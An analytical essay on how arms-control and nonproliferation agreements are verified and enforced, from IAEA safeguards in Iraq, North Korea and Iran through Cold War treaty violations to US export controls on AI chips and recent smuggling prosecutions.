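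Iraq also planned something close to the example above. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash effort to extract enough highly enriched uranium for about one weapon from safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors accounted for the fuel in November and were not due back for months. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 ended the effort. The IAEA learned of the effort only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

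Iraq's secret plants showed that inspectors had access to too few places, and its crash effort to build a bomb showed that they visited too rarely. The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993, which led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

### North Korea, caught early

North Korea offers the best evidence of the inspectors' technical skill. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let a safeguards agreement take effect until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had produced about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and analysed the particles they collected.

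Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of 14.35 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. About 4.7 percent of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, 9.2 percent after two and 13.5 percent after three. The North Korean samples pointed to several separations in different years rather than one in 1990, so the country had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

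In February 1993, more than 13 years before North Korea's first nuclear test, the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites there. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council that April. The Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. China was reluctant to punish its neighbour, and a military strike risked a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

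The United States instead negotiated a 1994 agreement under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants, with inspectors present, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze held for eight years, but the agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. Detection had been early and accurate, but the government wanted a bomb more than it wanted to avoid the measures others were willing to take.

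### Iran, from exposure to bombing

An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Iran had been working on enrichment in secret since the 1980s. It did not yet have to report the unfinished plant, because the rule it then followed required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2009, the United States, Britain and France exposed another enrichment plant, at Fordow, days after Iran had hurriedly told the IAEA about it.

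Exposure seems to have changed Iran's behaviour. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its organised work on weapon design in 2003, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the revelations. The American invasion of Iraq, also in 2003, may have frightened its leaders too. But Iran went on enriching uranium, despite several rounds of UN sanctions from 2006. A 2015 agreement cut its stockpile and number of centrifuges and added much closer monitoring. Denying Iran this material and equipment raised the estimated time it would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year, which gave inspectors more time.

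The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the stricter rule on reporting new plants. Inspectors still measured its growing stock of 60 percent enriched uranium, so for four years other countries knew roughly how large the stock was, but they had no agreed way to stop its growth.

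On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel started bombing that day, and the visit never took place, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel had been preparing the attack for months, so the board's finding probably did not cause it. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June.

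The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating and ended most inspections. When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That contains up to 0.6 × 440.9 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach the 90 percent typical of weapons.

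A small hidden plant could finish the enrichment. The physicist Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, calculated that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium a year would probably occupy about 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. A plant that started from 60 percent material could be far smaller.

Attempts to bring inspectors back have failed. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, agreed in Cairo in September to a procedure for inspections, and ended that agreement in November after the IAEA's board passed another resolution. In early February 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, and asked for access. Iran replied that normal safeguards were impracticable while threats continued and would be inconsistent with its security. On 28 February the United States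 and Israel attacked again, hitting some nuclear sites.

By November 2026 the large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but nobody outside Iran could say where all the uranium was. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Its guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month (Reuters, *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says*, 2025), and 17 months had passed since the bombing began.

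Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, ruled out sending "a single atom" of Iran's enriched uranium abroad in an interview, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Ten days later, the foreign minister said Iran could accept a deal on the stockpile if the uranium stayed in the country, a condition that conflicts with American demands, according to El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026).

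The bombing made a weapon harder to build and probably delayed one, since Iran would have to rebuild the plants it lost or replace them with hidden ones. It also made whatever Iran does next harder to detect. Whether that trade-off was worthwhile depends mostly on how much of the uranium Iran can still reach and whether it has working centrifuges that nobody has found. Iran's leaders may also conclude that telling inspectors where a plant is helps an enemy bomb it, which would make them less likely to declare plants in future. However, the Western governments on the IAEA's board blame the lack of access on Iran's refusal to cooperate.

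### What suppliers withheld

Governments also restrict what their companies may sell. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The reactor was not under IAEA safeguards. In response, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on conditions for selling nuclear equipment. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the group extended these conditions to many machine tools and materials that also have ordinary industrial uses.

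Pakistan got around the early export controls. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan returned to Pakistan from the Netherlands in 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. He then bought parts from European firms, often legally, because the export lists named complete centrifuges but not all their components. Pakistan was making weapon-grade uranium by the early to mid-1980s.

Iran bought designs and parts from Khan's network in 1987 but enriched uranium on a meaningful scale only in 2006. Controls were tighter by then, and American pressure had persuaded Russia to drop a centrifuge sale and China to drop a uranium conversion plant, though Iran built the conversion plant anyway. Iran took about ten years longer than Pakistan, which suggests that these restrictions slowed it down. They may not explain the whole difference, because Pakistan had more urgency after India's test and Khan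 had worked with the technology.

Libya relied on imports even more. It bought much of an enrichment plant from the same network but never got it running. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts, and two months later Libya gave up the programme. It was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, so the seizure was probably not the only reason.

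The political scientist Jacques Hymans found a similar slowdown across countries. Successful weapon projects that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, while later ones took about seventeen. Supplier controls tightened over that period, but Hymans mostly blames bad management by dictators who bullied their scientists and rewarded loyalty over competence. If so, export controls explain less of the slowdown, although a badly run project is presumably also delayed more when it cannot buy parts.

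Denial also leads countries to look for substitutes. Iraq chose calutrons partly because the United States had published the wartime designs and exporters had little reason to watch for the parts. The IAEA thought in 1983 that embargoes had slowed the spread of sensitive technology, but would become steadily less effective and might push some countries to build their own plants outside safeguards. By then, ten or more countries had learned to enrich uranium even though the techniques were still secret. Scott Kemp, a centrifuge specialist, argued in 2014 that many countries could now build simple centrifuges without imports. Export controls may therefore delay a country for years without determining whether it eventually succeeds.

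### Late warnings and bombs that nobody built

Critics of safeguards can point to a poor record of detecting secret programs. Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria all pursued secret nuclear work while they belonged to the NPT. The IAEA's own measurements gave the first firm proof only in North Korea. In the other countries, the first public warning came from a war, exiles or foreign intelligence services. The IAEA was told about Syria's secret reactor in 2008, a year after Israel bombed it. Cochran makes the more basic objection that some materials can be made into a bomb so quickly that no realistic inspection schedule can give enough warning.

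Defenders answer that this list leaves out every government that considered a bomb and decided against it. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. No country is known to have made a bomb by secretly diverting safeguarded material while inspections continued. The countries that cheated mostly built separate, hidden plants, which cost more and took longer. The IAEA had intended the risk of detection to make diversion the less attractive route.

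The low number of nuclear states is weak evidence by itself. Many countries never wanted a bomb, and others had an American or Soviet ally to protect them. The political scientist Nicholas Miller offers a better test. If the threat of sanctions works, countries that depend heavily on the United States should seldom start a weapons programme once they know the penalty, and those that do start should be those with little to lose. Miller finds roughly this pattern after American laws made sanctions much more predictable in the late 1970s. Such a deterrent effect would also explain why sanctions look so ineffective against North Korea and Iran, since countries that were easier to deter never had to be sanctioned.

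Taiwan's case shows that detection can restrain a government when the threatened response is believable. In the 1970s, inspectors and American officials voiced suspicions about Taiwan's nuclear research, and Taiwan promised to stop work that could lead to a bomb. In January 1988, a senior nuclear scientist who was spying for the CIA fled to the United States with evidence that the work had continued. American officials demanded that Taiwan close the research reactor that could supply its plutonium, and it did so the same year. Taiwan relied on the United States for weapons, reactor fuel and protection against China, so it had far more to lose from American anger than North Korea did.

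## What followed when arms treaties were broken

Taiwan closed its reactor because it had reason to fear what the United States would do if it refused. Few arms controllers were thinking about the consequences a violator would face when Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). The nuclear powers were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the debate was about whether instruments could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Iklé argued that even excellent instruments would not deter a government that expected to gain from a violation after other countries had responded.

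### Four ways to react

Iklé set out the possible reactions in the 1960 study and in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes and reassesses the article. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget too quickly. The injured country's government might not do much either. It could impose political or economic sanctions, but these would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one. They would also be hard to keep up once they interfered with policies that seemed more important than a violation nobody could undo.

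The injured country could also take military measures, such as resuming its own tests, to restore the balance that would have existed without the treaty. A violator risks little from this. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If nobody notices the cheating, the violator gains an advantage, and if somebody does, it ends up roughly where it would have been without the treaty.

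The inequality for when misuse pays can show the difference. In its earlier form the actor kept its gain, B, even after a response. If the response takes the gain away and the attempt is otherwise sure to succeed, cheating pays when

(1 − d·r)B − C − d·r·P > 0

where P is any punishment beyond restoring the balance. With B = 100 and C = 10, and no extra punishment, others must detect the violation and respond more than 90 percent of the time to deter it. If P is 100, just over 45 percent is enough.

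Iklé therefore put more hope in measures that go beyond restoration, such as a military build-up that leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. These measures also burden the injured country, which has to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race. They deter a potential violator only if it believes the injured country would accept the expense and the risk.

Forty years later, Roberts found the problem almost unchanged, even though the United States had joined more than 30 arms control agreements, many with their own bodies for handling complaints, and governments had become better at targeting sanctions. Most of the newer treaties had many members, and a violation often threatened only a few of them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. Many allies also distrusted American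 evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxic "yellow rain" in Asia. Roberts found few cases where a violating country had returned to compliance without a change of regime.

### A radar in Siberia

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences, so that each would remain exposed to the other's retaliation. Such a defence would need very large radars, which take five to seven years to build. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, more than 700 km from the nearest border and facing north-east across Siberia.

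American intelligence found the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in July 1983. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) says construction began in 1981 or 1982, so detection took a year or two. The Soviets had not tried to hide the radar and could not have done so, since one of its buildings was about 80 metres tall. According to later Russian accounts, Soviet officials knew that the site was illegal and expected the Americans to find it quickly. They chose it anyway because a lawful site at Norilsk would have meant building on permafrost at much greater cost, and because they thought the United States would treat the violation as a technicality and do almost nothing about it.

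The United States protested within months. Soviet delegates replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, although it pointed towards the horizon. President Reagan announced military responses to Soviet violations only in May 1986, almost three years after the discovery, and none was specific to the radar. The United States would continue with weapons programmes it already wanted, speed up work on a cruise missile, and stop observing the limits in SALT II, a treaty it had never ratified. In March 1987 Reagan told Congress that compliance with old agreements was essential for new ones, but he signed a new one nine months later, much as Iklé had predicted.

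However, the United States refused every settlement that left the radar standing. Mikhail Gorbachev offered to stop work on it if the Americans stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain, and later offered to turn it into an international space centre. In September 1989 he agreed to dismantle it without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister called the radar a clear violation. The Soviet Union had spent six years defending a radar that never went into service, and gave American critics of arms control their best example of Soviet cheating.

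Koch and colleagues credit steady pressure from the top of the American government, combined with Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. The two are hard to separate. The American demand hardly changed between 1983 and 1989, but the Soviet government did, and Gorbachev had more to lose from a quarrel because he wanted Western goodwill and lower military spending.

### Germ weapons under a treaty without inspectors

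The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government had started expanding its germ weapons programme before the convention took effect, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug and vaccine institutes. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

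In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in March 1980, five years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, provided much firmer evidence of a Soviet weapons program when he defected to Britain in October 1989, after more than 14 years of violation.

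The American and British governments waited about seven months and then protested in private. They were negotiating with Gorbachev over German unification and nuclear weapons, and did not want a public quarrel. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and agreed to visits by American and British experts. The visits petered out within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

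The Soviet Union gained a large arsenal, including weaponised smallpox, and its main loss was the money it spent. Roberts points out that the United States could not restore the balance with biological weapons of its own, because it had given them up in 1969 and saw little value in having them back.

In *Experience and Challenges in WMD Treaty Verification* (2006), John Carlson, who headed Australia's nuclear safeguards office, blames violations of the Biological Weapons Convention on its lack of verification. But inspectors would have struggled, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and put American biodefence and commercial secrets at risk.

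### A missile tested in two halves

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles within three years and allowed inspections for another ten years, a period that Koch and colleagues say seemed long enough at the time. The inspections ended in 2001. Russia later developed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile that the United States says broke the treaty.

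The treaty let each side test sea-launched and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land. According to American intelligence, Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Either kind of test could look lawful alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. American officials said that flight tests began in 2008 and that they had identified a possible violation by the end of 2011. Continuing inspections for more years might not have revealed the violation sooner, because inspectors had visited only declared sites.

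The Obama administration raised concerns about the 9M729 missile with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in July 2014. The United States imposed the first real penalties under President Trump in December 2017, about six years after detection. It sanctioned two Russian companies and began research on a missile of its own. By then Russia had deployed the 9M729. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

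Russia gained a missile that can reach much of Europe but lost the treaty's protection against American ground-launched missiles. Russia says its missile's range is under 500 km. The United States tested a ground-launched missile 16 days after the treaty ended and sent launchers to the Philippines in 2024. This response was roughly the restorative kind that Iklé thought would deter little. It may have deterred even less, because Russian leaders had complained for years that the treaty bound them and not China. American officials had the same complaint, so the United States left partly for its own reasons.

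### How soon is soon enough

No inspection system catches everything, so American governments have needed a standard for what is good enough. In the 1970s they asked for "adequate" verification, which meant that the United States could identify cheating large enough to threaten its security, in time to make a sufficient response. Reagan's officials thought this too lax and demanded "effective" verification. The arms negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that this meant the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant breach of a treaty's limits early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

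The two definitions are nearly the same. Under both, as under the IAEA's goal of timely detection, inspectors must be able to find a violation before it matters. But Reagan's officials were stricter in practice, pushing for on-site inspections and arguing that even a minor violation could set a precedent for worse ones.

Whether a treaty violation is militarily significant depends on the forces of the country at risk. The Pentagon concluded in a 2012 report that Russia could not gain a significant military advantage by cheating on the New START treaty, mainly because American missile submarines would survive an attack. A country with a few vulnerable missiles would need far better verification.

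Krasnoyarsk would count as a success under both standards, since the United States found the radar years before it could have operated. American officials also suspected the Russian missile about five years before Russia deployed it. But the standards measure only whether a government has time to respond, and the United States mostly did not use the time it had to respond to the missile. Some of the delay probably went into deciding what the evidence proved. A 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warned that judging a violation takes much more than a satellite photograph and always involves politics.

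### Why governments refuse inspectors

An arms race is expensive, and rivals could often save money by agreeing to keep the same balance with fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they seldom do so mainly because inspections would reveal more than whether a state is complying. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could open its bases and factories until its rival was satisfied. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Inspections of AI data centres raise a similar problem.

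In their model, one state can secretly arm while another monitors it. In each period the first state can spend k on a weapon, which it obtains with probability λ. Having the weapon leaves it better off by G than being caught and punished. An agreement saves the two states a total of S, and the monitoring state can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses the reward if monitors notice, which happens with probability τ, or if it completes the weapon, which the model assumes everyone then learns about. Leaving out the discount for waiting a period, the state will comply if

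[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Suppose S = 40, G = 100, k = 4 and λ = 0.2. The right-hand side is 16, so monitors need at least a 25 percent chance of noticing. If the state can arm faster (λ = 0.3) and nothing else changes, they need at least 50 percent.

Suppose that any inspection with more than a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation would also reveal so many of the inspected state's weaknesses that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the agreement. The slower state can still accept inspectors, but the faster one cannot, because any inspection thorough enough to satisfy its rival would leave it open to attack.

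Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in yards where spies and reporters could count them. They did not limit air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers and only inspectors could have monitored them. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

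During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missile numbers failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks succeeded after satellites made it possible to count missile silos. Satellites were not enough to monitor intermediate-range (INF) missiles, which moved on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but its officials then realised that this would let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. It instead proposed access to a single missile plant, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

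No such compromise emerged in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. Iraq no longer had the weapons when Roberts listed it as a failure of enforcement in 2001.

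### What would weaken this account

Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be easier to reach when both sides trust an outside inspector, when better sensors make inspectors unnecessary, or when both societies are fairly open. Their account would look weaker if agreements were no more common under those conditions, or if governments often accepted inspections that endangered them.

A harder problem is that the danger of inspections depends partly on how the inspected government judges it. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet leaders decided that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence, so they stopped seeing inspections as a serious threat. Coe and Vaynman count this as support for their argument about the conflict between transparency and security. But perhaps Gorbachev wanted a treaty first and then found reasons to tolerate inspectors. If that is how it usually happens, the conflict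 explains less than it seems to.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the two sides must be open to some bargain before verification matters. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because Russia and China want to overturn the stability that the United States wants to preserve. Coe and Vaynman would reply that even bitter rivals should prefer to compete at lower cost. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several treaties while each was trying to weaken the other.

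Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that a treaty does not slow the response to cheating. They reason that with perfect and harmless monitoring, even a state that responds slowly loses nothing by making a deal, because it would have been just as slow without one. Iklé's argument and the INF case suggest that a treaty can slow the response. A government that wants to save a treaty has a reason to wait, so a cautious state might refuse a deal even with perfect inspections.

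### Inspections under New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host could keep under covers to hide their design. For nine years, both governments found these inspections sufficiently informative and safe.

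The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to restart them in August 2022. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's exchange of information, though it said it would respect the limits. Vladimir Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bomber bases while helping Ukraine attack them. Ukrainian drones had hit one of those bases two months earlier, so the complaint fits Coe and Vaynman's account well. But Russia may also have been using the treaty to put pressure on Ukraine's supporters.

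New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, the Kremlin said talks should already have begun, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

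Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits, since it has somewhat more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Inspectors cannot settle a disagreement over who should accept limits and how many weapons each country may keep.

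By early December 2026, nothing had replaced the inspections. The United States and Russia can still use satellites to count each other's silos, submarines and bombers, but satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile.

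## Export controls on AI chips

A government can withhold its exports without the agreement of the country it wants to restrain, whereas an arms treaty works only if that country signs and complies. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to stop China from buying the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. American officials say they want to keep China's military and intelligence services from using advanced AI.

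In the inequality for when misuse is worthwhile, export controls should raise C, the effort of assembling enough compute, and lower s, the chance that the project succeeds. But chips are small, valuable and easy to resell, so the controls work only if somebody notices where the chips go.

### Few suppliers

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these, and the Netherlands has never let it ship one to China. A handful of governments can therefore cut off the supply of advanced chips. Centrifuge parts are harder to cut off because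 dozens of firms could make them.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the American rules. It measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

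Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit under the limits. The first rules covered only chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with each other, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which computed as fast as an H100 but exchanged data more slowly. BIS banned the H800 a year later, and Nvidia replaced it with the much weaker H20.

### What China may buy

The United States now allows exports of some stronger chips. In January 2026, BIS's rule on advanced computing exports (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS now decides these applications case by case. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies for this review. The newer Blackwell B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

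The conditions published in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia sold a million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 to Chinese ones. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers so that it doesn't rent the chips to anyone BIS has barred.

*Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. American policy is therefore now to keep China about a generation behind, rather than to deny it advanced chips altogether.

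### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the controls by renting computing power instead of buying chips. BIS had decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For example, a data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese developer train models on them from Beijing.

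A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November narrowed this gap. BIS's announcement (2026) describes the aim as bringing the treatment of remote access into line with that of physical shipments. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That equals

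12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or about 330 B200s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s for about 57 days. With 760 such chips and the same efficiency, the job would take about five months. A developer could therefore still train a model of that size on rented chips without anyone needing a licence, though much larger projects would be impractical. BIS adds up the compute of data centres that an operator has linked together. A customer might get round this by renting from several operators whose sites are not linked, but it would be hard to train one model across them.

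Data centre operators that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they may "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily take back chips in another country, but an operator that expects to need the next generation of chips would lose a lot if BIS restricted exports to it.

Enforcing the rule requires knowing who the customer is. A Chinese company can rent chips through a firm registered in Singapore, and the data center's operator may not look hard for the firm's real owner if it pays on time. BIS cannot tell from outside the data center whose model is running.

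The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks smugglers have used these countries as transit points. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Chinese-owned firms outside China already needed licences, as BIS reminded exporters in its May 2026 guidance.

### Bills before Congress

Some members of Congress want to limit the president's freedom to approve sales. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December to add it and two other bills to the annual defence bill. Politico called this a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*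 (2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, and President Trump would still have to sign it.

When lawmakers first moved to add three chip measures to the bill in July, the Chinese government called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs*). At the time, the measures included the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies such as the Netherlands to adopt American limits on chipmaking machines.

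### The Super Micro case

The largest smuggling case so far shows how much a licensing rule relies on inspectors. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the allegations.

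Liaw and Chang first worked with brokers who had customers in China. They then told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers from Super Micro as if for their own use. False documents named that company as the end user, which got the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

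The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The specific allegation is that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though press reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled.

Super Micro's own auditors inspected the buyer's warehouse three months later, in August 2025. The defendants had filled it with thousands of non-working dummy servers that looked real. The auditors counted 2,107 servers, and one of the auditors was staying with a buyer in the region at the time, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

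In December a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the same purchases. Beforehand, a surveillance camera filmed Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto dummies. During the visit, Sun allegedly pretended to be an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

Counting boxes and reading labels is a poor test when the people being inspected have had time to prepare. If half the servers in a warehouse are dummies, an inspector who picks five at random and turns them on has a 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. If nearly all are dummies, testing one is usually enough. In this case, the real servers had already been in China for months, so detection could help punish the people responsible and discourage others, but it came too late to keep the chips from their buyers.

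Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea agreement requires him to help prosecutors if they ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. The allegations against both are unproven. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which has dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two.

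### Other routes to China

On 1 October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) says Lui obtained American servers, hid their destination with false paperwork, and sent them through other countries to China. An FBI official said the Chinese government was the buyer. Prosecutors have charged Lui with three counts, which are also allegations.

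Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. Prosecutors in Florida say a property company that had never completed a property deal bought Nvidia chips for China. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to send chips through Thailand. In Houston, warehouse workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN. A businessman in that case, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling in 2025, and prosecutors put the exports and attempted exports at about $160 million. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers, 74 of which they say reached China.

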